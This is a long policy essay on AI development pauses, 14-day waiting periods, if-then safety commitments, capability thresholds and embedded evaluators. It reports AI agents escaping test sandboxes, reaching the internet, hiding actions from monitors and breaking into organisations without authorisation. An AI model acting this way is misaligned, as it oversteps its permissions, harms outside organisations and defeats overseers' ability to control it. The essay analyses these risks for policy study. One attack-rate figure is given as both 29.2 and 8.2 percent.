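| Waiting period | How long a new use has to wait | Faults that testers can find in that time | Some faults appear only in ordinary use |
| Pilot rule | Which people, places or firms the rule covers | Whether the rule works and people can live with it | Conditions during the pilot may be unusual |

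Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview shows the benefits and drawbacks of restricting access. In April 2026, the company gave the model to selected organisations to find weaknesses in important software before attackers did. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, the project found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer's opinion column, notes that an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. Amodei wrote that holding Mythos back from February to June also probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months.

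OpenAI restricted both who could use GPT-6 Astra and what they could do with it. It released the model to a limited set of organisations in September 2026 and then to paying ChatGPT users. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. AISI ran a pre-release version in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, and in 29.2 percent of runs the model carried out an attack that nobody had requested. The safety of wide access therefore depends on the safeguards around the model.

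Restricting public access doesn't settle whether to wait, because the developer's researchers can still use the model. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying public release without also delaying development and internal use. HotHardware reports that the still-unreleased Mythos Preview made an internal optimisation task run about 52 times faster. Claude Opus 4 had achieved a threefold speedup about a year earlier.

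OpenAI has also staged internal use, a closer precedent for the waiting rule. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes limited internal use of a model built to work on long tasks. The company suspended access after staff saw failures that its tests had missed. It then wrote new tests based on those failures, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole tasks and restored limited access. Some faults appear only when people give a model ordinary work. Safety researchers could miss these faults if only they use the model during the wait, so it makes sense to follow the wait with a period of limited use instead of giving every team access on day 15.

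OpenAI now requires one safety review before a model moves from sealed research systems to internal use and another before it goes to outside customers, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Anthropic tried a 24-hour wait before adopting the 14-day one. In February 2026, it delayed wide internal use of an early version of Mythos Preview while staff reviewed the model's alignment. The company later reported that early versions had acted recklessly, sometimes during internal use, so the review hadn't caught everything.

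Regulatory sandboxes are better suited to products than to internal research. In a sandbox under the EU's AI Act, a company and a national authority agree on a plan for developing or testing an AI system before it goes on the market. A company that follows the plan in good faith avoids fines under the Act but remains liable for damage to others. The Act gave each member state until 2 August 2026 to set up a sandbox, but amendments in July extended the deadline. Spain started early, choosing 12 high-risk systems in 2025 and using the experience to write compliance guides.

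In the UK, individual regulators run their own sandboxes. The Financial Conduct Authority opened the best-known one in 2016 for financial products, and a 2020 study by economists at the Bank for International Settlements and elsewhere found that firms raised about 15 percent more capital after entering it. That is useful evidence about investment but not about customer safety. The British medicines regulator has a similar scheme for medical AI. A sandbox would offer little to a developer facing the waiting question, since there is no legal waiting requirement for a regulator to relax.

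Stockholm's pilot rule is a better model for handling a dispute. From January to July 2006, the city charged drivers to enter its centre. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, though the city had also added buses. Most residents had opposed the charge, but 53 percent of valid votes in a September referendum were for keeping it. Many people changed their minds after living with the charge. An AI waiting rule is less likely to change minds this way, because the public can't see its benefits the way drivers could see emptier roads.

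### The 14-day wait as an experiment

Anthropic calls the 14-day wait an experiment, but the commitment that Häggström quotes from Amodei's essay gives no measure of success. Tech Trenches also finds nothing in the essay about who would verify the wait, record which jobs used the new model, or publish that record. The table compares the commitment with what a proper trial would need.

| Part of the trial | Anthropic's commitment | A possible addition |
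|---|---|---|
| Claim | The wait is a first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement | The wait reveals serious faults that earlier tests missed |
| Comparison | None | Earlier tests of the same model, and projects that get it later at random |
| Measure | None | Serious faults by day of discovery, up to day 100 |
| Size and length | 14 days for each model that advances the frontier | A review after two models or six months |
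| Rules for change | Anthropic may lengthen the wait | A longer wait if most serious faults appear after day 14 |
| Who sees results | Not stated | Embedded evaluators see the full log and the public sees the counts |

The claim about slowing development is almost impossible to test directly. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much a 14-day wait would delay AI development if the company kept it up throughout "takeoff", the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. The median delay is about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and four weeks for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

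These figures are far below Häggström's 84 days, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Both come from the same AI Futures Project model of AI progress, so their agreement doesn't confirm either one. Since forecasts for these milestones differ by years, nobody will be able to observe a delay of a few weeks.

The random comparison between projects could at least show how much the newest model speeds up research. The company and its critics could then replace a guess in the forecasting model with the measured figure, which would be useful however the wait affects the date of superintelligence.

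The trial can also show whether a company can follow such a rule. Lifland thinks the wait is worthwhile partly because it provides practice in slowing development. Anthropic could count how often staff asked for exemptions and how often they disagreed about whether a project was safety research or capabilities research. If it can't apply a 14-day rule consistently to its own staff, Congress should not expect a 90-day rule with the same wording to work across the industry.

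*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), published on LessWrong, proposes a design that would make the rule easier to check. A developer would send an auditor a "hash", a short fingerprint of a model version's exact weights, and could then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The period would begin at 10 days and might rise to 90. The rule would cover versions saved during training, so researchers couldn't avoid it by using an early one.

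Training could continue during the wait, because blocking it would give the developer a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of a single version to deal with a specific incident.

A hash shows which version the developer registered and when, but not who has used it, so the auditor would also need access to usage logs. That access could be hard to get. Zvi Mowshowitz says in thezvi that AI companies have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. As a compromise, the evaluators could check the logs in private and publish only the number of violations.

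### When the trial is itself dangerous

A test of dangerous abilities can harm people who never agreed to take part, as several cybersecurity evaluations did in 2026. In some, a contractor's supposedly isolated system was connected to the internet, and in one case a fictional target had the same name as a real website. In another, models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. SC Media reports that two of the organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusion until the company told them.

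This limits which comparisons a developer can responsibly make. At the 8.2 percent rate in AISI's test, 540 runs without the new safeguard would produce about 44 unauthorised actions, and the 540 with it would still produce about 22 if it worked as hoped. On the open internet, some of these could be attacks on real companies, so a developer should test the safeguard in a sealed simulation first. The developer should then add live access only in small steps, and never remove existing protections just to create a comparison group.

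Instructing a model to stay inside a simulation is not enough to contain it. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out. SC Media recommends recording the exact version and configuration used in each run, so that an evaluator who later finds a faulty setup can identify every run it affected.

Developers also need a way to halt a run. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes an OpenAI system that alerts safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, then pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic's system automatically blocks what looks like an escape attempt and ends the task. Blocking immediately is safer when a test could reach outsiders, because an agent can do a lot of damage in half an hour.

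Holding a model back has its own risks. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that merely storing a powerful model can be an unacceptable risk if someone might steal its weights. During a 14-day wait, the weights are still on the developer's computers and could be stolen. The wait makes sense only if the developer can protect them at least as well during testing as it otherwise would.

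The decision to run a trial should depend on the worst harm it could plausibly cause as well as the average harm. If the first failure could be both catastrophic and irreversible, even a very small trial is too risky. The developer should limit itself to simulations, weaker models or theoretical work, although the results will be less informative.

### When results fail to carry over

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. They may also mistake a real situation for a test, which is dangerous too. Nolan reports that Mythos 5 still believed it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it had reached the live internet. Developers can make tests more realistic by taking real conversations from an earlier model, removing personal details and having the new model write the next reply. But old conversations can't show what people will ask a more capable model to do.

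Short tests can also miss problems that build up over time. Anthropic researchers argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Problems with groups of agents, long tasks and memory are particularly hard to find quickly, which is why annawang would wait longer as models improve. Testing one agent at a time would not have reproduced the swarm's attack on Hugging Face in July.

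A small group of users may not be representative. The organisations that received Mythos Preview employ security experts and wanted to fix their software, so their good experience is weak evidence of what criminals would do with the same model. Similarly, Anthropic volunteered for its 14-day rule, while a legal requirement would also cover companies that think waiting is pointless and have a strong incentive to look for loopholes. A regulator could learn more by including a reluctant company in the pilot.

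Conditions can also change after a successful trial. In 2005, the US Securities and Exchange Commission suspended its restrictions on short selling (betting that a share price will fall) for about a third of the stocks in an index of 3,000. It found little harm and removed the restrictions for all stocks in 2007. The financial crisis followed, and in 2010 the Commission introduced a new restriction for stocks that fall sharply in a day. The pilot was large and well designed, but it took place in fairly calm markets. A waiting rule that works while Anthropic has a comfortable lead might also fail when a rival is about to overtake it, so a regulator should repeat the trial under competitive pressure before relying on the result.

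### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and companies depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. Amodei's argument that a slowdown in 2023 would have taught people little concerns the first half of the dilemma. The second half may already apply, since Anthropic now has public shareholders as well as customers who expect better models.

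Collingridge's own answer was to give up on predicting the harm and make decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to fix. A 14-day wait is easy to change, but as things stand its mistakes wouldn't show up quickly, because the commitment doesn't say what the company will count.

Others have questioned whether people know so little at the start. Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt argued in 2010 that people can already tell something about a technology's likely effects from the purposes behind it. Developers could foresee, without a break-in, that a model trained to hack might attack the wrong target. Audley Genus and Andy Stirling put more weight on power, arguing in 2018 that controlling a technology also requires openness about who is steering it and in whose interests. On that view, letting outsiders see the log of the 14-day wait matters at least as much as getting the number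 of days right.

Supporters of "permissionless innovation", such as the American policy analyst Adam Thierer, would generally let people try new technologies and deal with problems as they arise. This is reasonable when the harm is limited and courts can compensate the victims, but it is a poor rule for failures that nobody can undo.

A staged trial can ease Collingridge's dilemma by producing evidence while a developer can still change course, but only if danger grows gradually enough to appear in the early stages. Aaron Scher's institute fears that AI far smarter than people could be deadly the first time it escapes control. If so, successful trials with weaker models would be poor evidence that the next, much more capable model is safe.

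## Setting conditions for continuing, stopping and revising

A staged trial protects people only if the developer acts on a bad result. Waiting customers and a close rival may put pressure on the company to carry on, so it should decide beforehand what it will do. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, called a promise of this kind an "if-then commitment" in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. If a model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability, the developer must have particular safeguards in place or hold the model back. People who disagree about the danger can often agree on such a rule. A sceptic who is sure the ability won't appear gives up little by accepting it, provided the test rarely raises false alarms.

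### Writing the commitment

In his November essay, Amodei writes that he thinks safe AI is possible and adds, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise doesn't specify what evidence would change the company's position, who would have to be convinced, or how quickly work would stop. Zvi Mowshowitz complains on his blog, thezvi, that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to notice that he was wrong and then act on it.

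OpenAI's 30-minute rule for monitoring alerts is much closer to a usable commitment. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively that the alarm is false. Staff should therefore pause even if they are unsure or disagree about the alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored models use. But the rule, as OpenAI describes it, sets no condition for restarting.

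A complete commitment has eight parts. The wording below is an illustration for the 14-day wait.

| Part | What it settles | Wording for the waiting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | What people will look for | Serious faults that earlier tests missed, found during the wait or in the three months after it |
| Threshold | How much is too much | One fault that could let the model tamper with its successor's training or act outside its permissions |
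| Margin for error | How to treat doubtful cases | A suspected fault counts until an outside evaluator rules it out |
| Action | What the developer will do | Keep the model and all its early versions out of capabilities research, or remove them if researchers already have them |
| Deadline | How quickly | Within 24 hours of the report |
| Person answerable | Who must act, and who can overrule them | The head of safety acts. Only the chief executive can overrule, in writing, with copies to the board and METR |
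| Conditions for resuming | What ends the restriction | The developer has fixed or contained the fault and passed new versions of the test, and METR has confirmed this in writing |
| Review | When the rule itself can change | After the second model or six months. The rule stays in force if the company misses the review |

Before adopting this wording, the developer should apply it to its last few models. If all of them would have failed, either the definition of a serious fault is too broad or the developer shouldn't have used those models in research. It is better to settle this early, because once a new model is waiting, staff will be tempted to avoid the argument by calling the next fault minor.

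The last row matters because, if a rule expired automatically, a company could escape it by doing nothing. A review can still end the rule, but somebody has to give a reason for ending it.

### How commitments and pauses fared in 2026

Most of the year's changes lacked several of these parts.

| Change | Trigger | Who decided | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February | Competition | Anthropic | Anyone could compare the old and new policies, but no outsider could enforce the old one |
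| EU postpones its high-risk duties, July | Late technical standards and pressure from industry | European Parliament and member states | The public, through published votes and legal texts |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | The Hugging Face attack and signs of critical hacking ability in Astra | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research examined the attack, but OpenAI judged its own readiness to restart |
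| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | An agent reached the internet from a supposedly closed environment | OpenAI | OpenAI ran the tests that preceded the restart |
| Anthropic delays pre-training, November | A higher internal standard, with no incident | Anthropic | Possibly METR's embedded team |

Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to halt training once a model crossed a set threshold, unless it was sure the model was safe. Semafor reports that the new policy allows more flexible responses, and that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". That is a serious reason, but Anthropic could have foreseen competition when it made the pledge. It could have written a condition about rivals into the original policy, so that outsiders knew how far they could rely on the pledge.

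Semafor also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested no AI company could slow down without help from regulators. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its next model on its own. Its circumstances had changed by then, since OpenAI had paused too and Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in its share sale, according to KTVU. Still, the delay is evidence that companies have more room to slow down than they sometimes claim.

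In its August pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. It also held back its largest planned training run until smaller runs had tested its safeguards and produced more evidence of alignment. It did not say how much evidence would be enough. The run began on 28 August, ten days after the announcement, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

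The security conditions were easier to check than the alignment condition, because a job either runs in an isolated environment or doesn't. They were still too weak. OpenAI had cut many of its training systems' internet connections but kept some for functions such as logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. On 20 September an agent in training got out and queried an outside chatbot.

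OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found weaknesses in almost every remaining connection. OpenAI repaired these and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days. It will keep its ban on internet access during training until it judges its safeguards adequate. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a lower standard than finding no route at all.

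OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had reported flaws found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One flaw would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

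Anthropic handled one part of its own summer slowdown better, by tying the end of the pause to finished work instead of a date. After its models had broken into three organisations, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet security "exit criteria" before going back. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* adds that some high-risk training environments stayed closed until staff had reviewed them by hand or updated the monitoring.

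The November delay is harder to assess. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, which gives a minimum length and a reason, that the company wanted better alignment and better protection for its model weights. The announcement doesn't specify what the new standard requires or what happens if Anthropic hasn't met it by January. One commenter on the LessWrong post wondered whether the company had simply finished one round of pre-training and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another thought a false claim this public would prompt a whistleblower to come forward. An embedded evaluator could check more directly whether the delay changed what the company did, by comparing the cluster's records for November with the company's earlier plans.

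Legal deadlines can move too, as they did in the EU. Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had argued that the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready, while campaign groups saw a concession to industry. The separate duties for general-purpose models stayed in force.

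But changing the law was a public process that took about eight months and needed the consent of two institutions, whereas Anthropic needed only its own consent. The EU case also suggests that if a deadline depends on somebody else's work, the commitment should specify what applies when that work is late.

### Why thresholds are hard to fix

The length of task that a model can complete is an appealing basis for a threshold because it is a single number with an everyday meaning, but the estimate can depend on how testers score runs in which the model cheats. They can defensibly count such a run as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring, so a company bound by a 40-hour limit could have passed or failed on the same evidence. METR did not consider the figures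 robust.

Measurement error also determines how much margin a threshold needs. Let D be the level that the parties consider dangerous, g the factor by which models may improve before the next test, and e the factor by which a test may understate their ability. The developer should act when the measured value reaches

T = D / (g × e).

Suppose the parties fear a model that can do 160 hours of work alone, that this figure doubles every four months, and that the developer tests every two months. Then g is √2, or about 1.41. If the test may be wrong by a factor of two, the developer should act at 160 / (1.41 × 2), or about 57 hours. If it may be wrong by a factor of 24, the spread in METR's estimates, the trigger falls to about 4.7 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeds that even on the lowest estimate. A margin wide enough to be safe would stop nearly everything, so both developers and their critics would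 benefit greatly from better measurement.

Companies also tend to revise thresholds just as their models reach them. OpenAI wrote most of its Preparedness Framework, which defines its "critical" levels, in 2023. By August 2026 its models were approaching or reaching those levels, and the company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Updating it makes sense because people learned a lot about AI in three years, but a company also has the most to gain from a looser rule when its models are reaching the threshold. An outside evaluator could reduce suspicion about the revision by applying both versions to the same model and publishing any difference in the result.

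### Perplexity as a limit

OpenAI's proposed alternative is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In November, the company's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use it to compare models and set shared safety standards. They would agree not to pass a perplexity limit until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough, for instance with a successor to the tools that read a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he set neither a first limit nor a date. The proposal therefore still lacks two of the eight parts.

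OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, and lower values again mean better prediction. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. An upgrade to a model at about 0.76 began producing major mathematical results. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. That uncertainty is the best argument for his measure, because a test for hacking or weapons design can't detect an ability that nobody thought to test for.

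Pachocki, quoted in Mint's *Explained*, lists differences between developers' test texts and training data among the measure's weaknesses. Even on the same text, differences in how models divide it into tokens can distort the comparison. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, but the second divides it into 10 percent fewer tokens. If the first scores 0.70 per token, the second scores 0.70 / 0.9, or about 0.78. The first would seem to have entered Pachocki's window, while the second would seem not to have reached the level of the mathematical breakthroughs. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this problem, but not the differences in training data.

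More seriously, perplexity measures only pre-training. Reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Over much of that period, METR's estimate of how long a task OpenAI's models could complete rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5. A perplexity limit alone would have missed nearly all of that progress.

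Nobody knows the lowest perplexity that a perfect predictor could reach. Pachocki expects perplexity to fall more slowly near that floor while each small drop brings a larger gain in ability, so evenly spaced limits would allow ever larger jumps in danger. For now, perplexity is more useful as a warning inside one company. A developer could promise a longer wait and a wider set of tests for any new model with clearly lower perplexity than the last. Anthropic prefers tests of particular abilities, but thezvi complains that Anthropic hasn't named a concrete measure of its own.

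### Binding rules or discretion

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the summer's slowdowns were a good first step. But he wants "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry instead of ad hoc decisions, and he thought companies still weren't using the extra time to build serious preventive controls. The events of 2026 mostly support him. Anthropic dropped a promise because of competition, and OpenAI twice decided for itself when it was ready to restart.

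Defenders of discretion can point to the November delay, which happened without an incident or a published threshold to prompt it. A fixed rule probably wouldn't have required it. A strict rule for stopping can also discourage a company from looking for faults, because finding one would force it to stop work.

The argument about rivals has a simple form. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post supposes that a careful developer thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if it leads and a 60 percent chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone then looks like a bad bet. But suppose the chance would be 95 percent if everyone stopped, and let x be the probability that the others follow. Stopping is better when

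0.95x + 0.60(1 − x) > 0.80,

which means that x must be above about 57 percent. A law that binds every serious competitor would push x well above that, so the same numbers that justify carrying on alone also justify asking for a common rule. There is another reason for one. Each developer may believe that it is the careful one, in which case none of them will stop voluntarily.

Companies can treat legal duties as paperwork, though. Mowshowitz notes in thezvi that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's SB 53 separate from its own scaling policy, which he takes as a sign that companies may file one document for the law and work from another. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from being sued for carelessness. Courts could then still hold a company responsible for an obvious danger that no threshold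 covered.

A legislature could bind developers to the parts of a commitment that go out of date slowly and leave the rest adjustable. It could require a published measure, a named person, a deadline and outside confirmation before a restart. An agency could then change the threshold as tests improve, and a company could always be stricter. Under such a law, OpenAI would have needed outside confirmation before 1 October. Its 11-day pause might have lasted a month, which is a real drawback, but the public would have had more than the company's word that the repairs worked.

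### Safety cases, incident reports and embedded evaluators

A threshold covers only dangers that somebody chose to measure. Requiring a safety case instead means a developer must argue from evidence that the next step is safe before it proceeds, so a lack of evidence counts against going ahead. Pachocki wants developers to agree on standards for attacking one another's safety cases before a model's first use. Somebody must also have the power to reject a weak case. METR found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, but METR could only publish that criticism and couldn't hold the model back.

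Incident reports can provide triggers that don't depend on forecasts, but only if they arrive in time. According to KTVU, Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026, but Google disclosed this in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. However, California's definition mostly requires death or injury, or a sharply increased risk of catastrophe, so it may not cover a model that breaks into a company and hurts nobody.

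A regulator also shouldn't compare developers by their number of incidents. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, partly because it searched its past records for it. A limit on total incidents would reward a company that hadn't searched. A better rule would set an automatic response to each serious incident and penalise late reporting.

Embedded evaluators can check both kinds of document against what the company does. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. The paper also says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

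METR's access is wide but narrower than "employee-like" suggests. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need permission to publish. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI first sought considerable control over publication, and both companies choose their own evaluators.

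These limits matter little for a plain waiting period. An evaluator doesn't need to see customer data or the model's design to confirm from usage logs that no capabilities team used a model before day 15. The limits matter much more for OpenAI's proposed condition that people can still monitor a model, because models with some designs may do more of their reasoning in a form that nobody can read. An evaluator who can't see the design would have to rely partly on the developer's description of it. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and disclose every limit on access. Those disclosures would at least show readers of an assessment what the evaluators could not check.

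## Where the whole procedure fails

Improving the map, trial or commitment can't prevent every failure. The procedure works only if people can learn from their mistakes and finish talking before the situation changes. It also depends on rivals taking part, developers sharing what they know, and parties arguing in good faith.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Trial and error works only if someone can still correct the error. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that those successes contributed to the neglect of safety warnings. Nine successful flights are weak evidence of safety, because at 95 percent confidence they rule out only failure rates above about 28 percent. After the explosion killed seven astronauts, NASA could still redesign the booster and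 fly again, but people could not redesign an AI system that had already taken control from them.

The procedure fails when a permanent harm also removes the chance to change course. Delay can do permanent harm without removing that chance. A patient may die while a regulator considers a drug, but the regulator can approve the next drug sooner. A developer can check for this kind of failure by asking what it would do the day after the worst plausible result. If nothing it could do would restore control, it can't rely on a trial.

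The best response is to act on predictions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts simulations and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harm. Scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before they detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it. Predictions about AI takeover are harder to check, so this response will not persuade every sceptic.

### Development faster than deliberation

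A full round of the procedure could take about a year and a half. This estimate adds the six-month review suggested for the waiting rule to the time that comparable exercises took.

| Stage | Comparable exercise | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what the parties disagree about | The 2023 experiment with worried experts and sceptics | 8 |
| Mapping the argument for one decision | The trial with a fictional robotics company | 12 |
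| Reaching agreement | The EU code of practice, from first draft to final text | 34 |
| Trying the measure | A six-month review | 26 |
| Total | | 80 |

Developers release frontier models much faster than the procedure can complete an 80-week round. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol by June 2026 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, or one about every 11 days, though some may be variants of the same underlying model. At one new model every 13 weeks, six would appear during a round. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow about 24-fold over the same period.

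The procedure is too slow when the evidence on the map is about a model that the developer has already replaced. The stages can overlap to save time, and a company acting alone can skip most of the negotiation, but legislation is harder to speed up. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to change completely.

Some matters change slowly, such as who decides and how much delay is acceptable. The parties can settle these once and re-examine only the facts that change with each model. Waiting periods also help, because they slow development and give people time to talk.

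### Rivals outside the agreement

Inspections and penalties can enforce an agreement, but only on developers that have joined it. In the American debate, the developer outside the agreement is usually a Chinese one. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium would cost the United States its competitive edge, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026).

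Chinese developers have shown little interest in waiting, and their government has sent mixed signals. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* describes a 14 September China Daily editorial that called the American proposals an attempt to preserve dominance. On the same day, a Chinese standards body warned that AI was tending towards recursive self-improvement and might develop faster than people could control. The warning gives the two countries a topic for talks but doesn't commit anyone in China to a slowdown.

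How far China would catch up depends on how much its developers rely on American work. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models six and a half months behind American ones, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that Chinese developers can train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked and use American chips. It estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help.

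If that is right, holding new models back from release would barely narrow the American lead, because Chinese developers would also have less to copy. A limit on AI-assisted research, such as a waiting period, would narrow the lead more, but ChinaTalk expects that it probably would not eliminate it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules are too small a burden to decide the race.

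Gould and Bostock's estimates show roughly how much of the American lead a waiting period could use up. If Chinese developers continued at full speed, the 37-day delay from a 14-day wait would use up about a fifth of a lead of six and a half months, and the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait would use up nearly two thirds. These figures are estimates because nobody has observed what China would do in a sustained American slowdown. Anthropic's pause in general releases is a weak test of how much Chinese developers depend on following American ones, since they can still learn from OpenAI's and Google's models.

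A regulator can check whether an agreement depends on a developer that hasn't joined it by adding one strong developer that ignores the agreement and comparing the options again. If the preferred option no longer looks worthwhile, the agreement has this weakness. Better protection for model weights and an early start for safety researchers are useful whatever rivals do, so a developer can adopt them immediately and make only longer waits depend on its rivals' actions.

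### Developers who hold the evidence

A regulator can't weigh evidence it hasn't seen. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, and Casper and colleagues complain that the company never published a report on what went wrong. They also quote legal guidance that warns companies about putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. If staff follow such advice, a regulator may have no records to request.

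Companies can also gain control over a decision by overwhelming officials with technical material, a tactic known as information capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines public comments on US AI policy and finds little evidence that comments alone have this effect. This finding is reassuring, but it doesn't cover private meetings or tests that companies never disclose.

Regulators should suspect a problem when every important number comes from the developer, or when they learn of incidents from a newspaper. Casper and colleagues recommend registering models, commissioning outside assessments and protecting whistleblowers. They would also let courts compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors, which would give companies a reason to keep good ones. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed allowed such comparisons.

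A regulator can go further and treat missing evidence as unfavourable to the developer. For instance, if a company won't show how often a safeguard failed, the regulator could assume it failed often. This works only if officials know what to ask for, so they would still need embedded evaluators or other people with inside knowledge.

### Parties who use process as a tactic

Some parties take part to delay action. Casper and colleagues describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Companies promoted doubt about the science and then cited that doubt as a reason not to act. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

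Competition with China can serve the same purpose. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg cited it in 2018, when he told senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave the United States behind. The argument could be true even though it suited his company.

Officials can also make a choice before they consult people about it. *Regulating AI* (2026) finds that US state reports on AI policy mostly treated the technology as inevitable and largely left out the possibility of slowing or refusing it. It also finds that industry had a disproportionate voice in the committees. Someone who responded to such a report could influence the safeguards but would find it hard to challenge the decision to adopt AI.

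A party that asks for another study should say which result would change its position, and the organiser of a consultation should say what response could change the decision. If neither can answer, the process is probably a delaying tactic or a formality. A fixed end date and disclosure of financial interests will help, but the parties must also agree on what happens if the deadline passes without a decision, because otherwise anyone who prefers the present situation can wait.

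### The dispute over evidence-based policy

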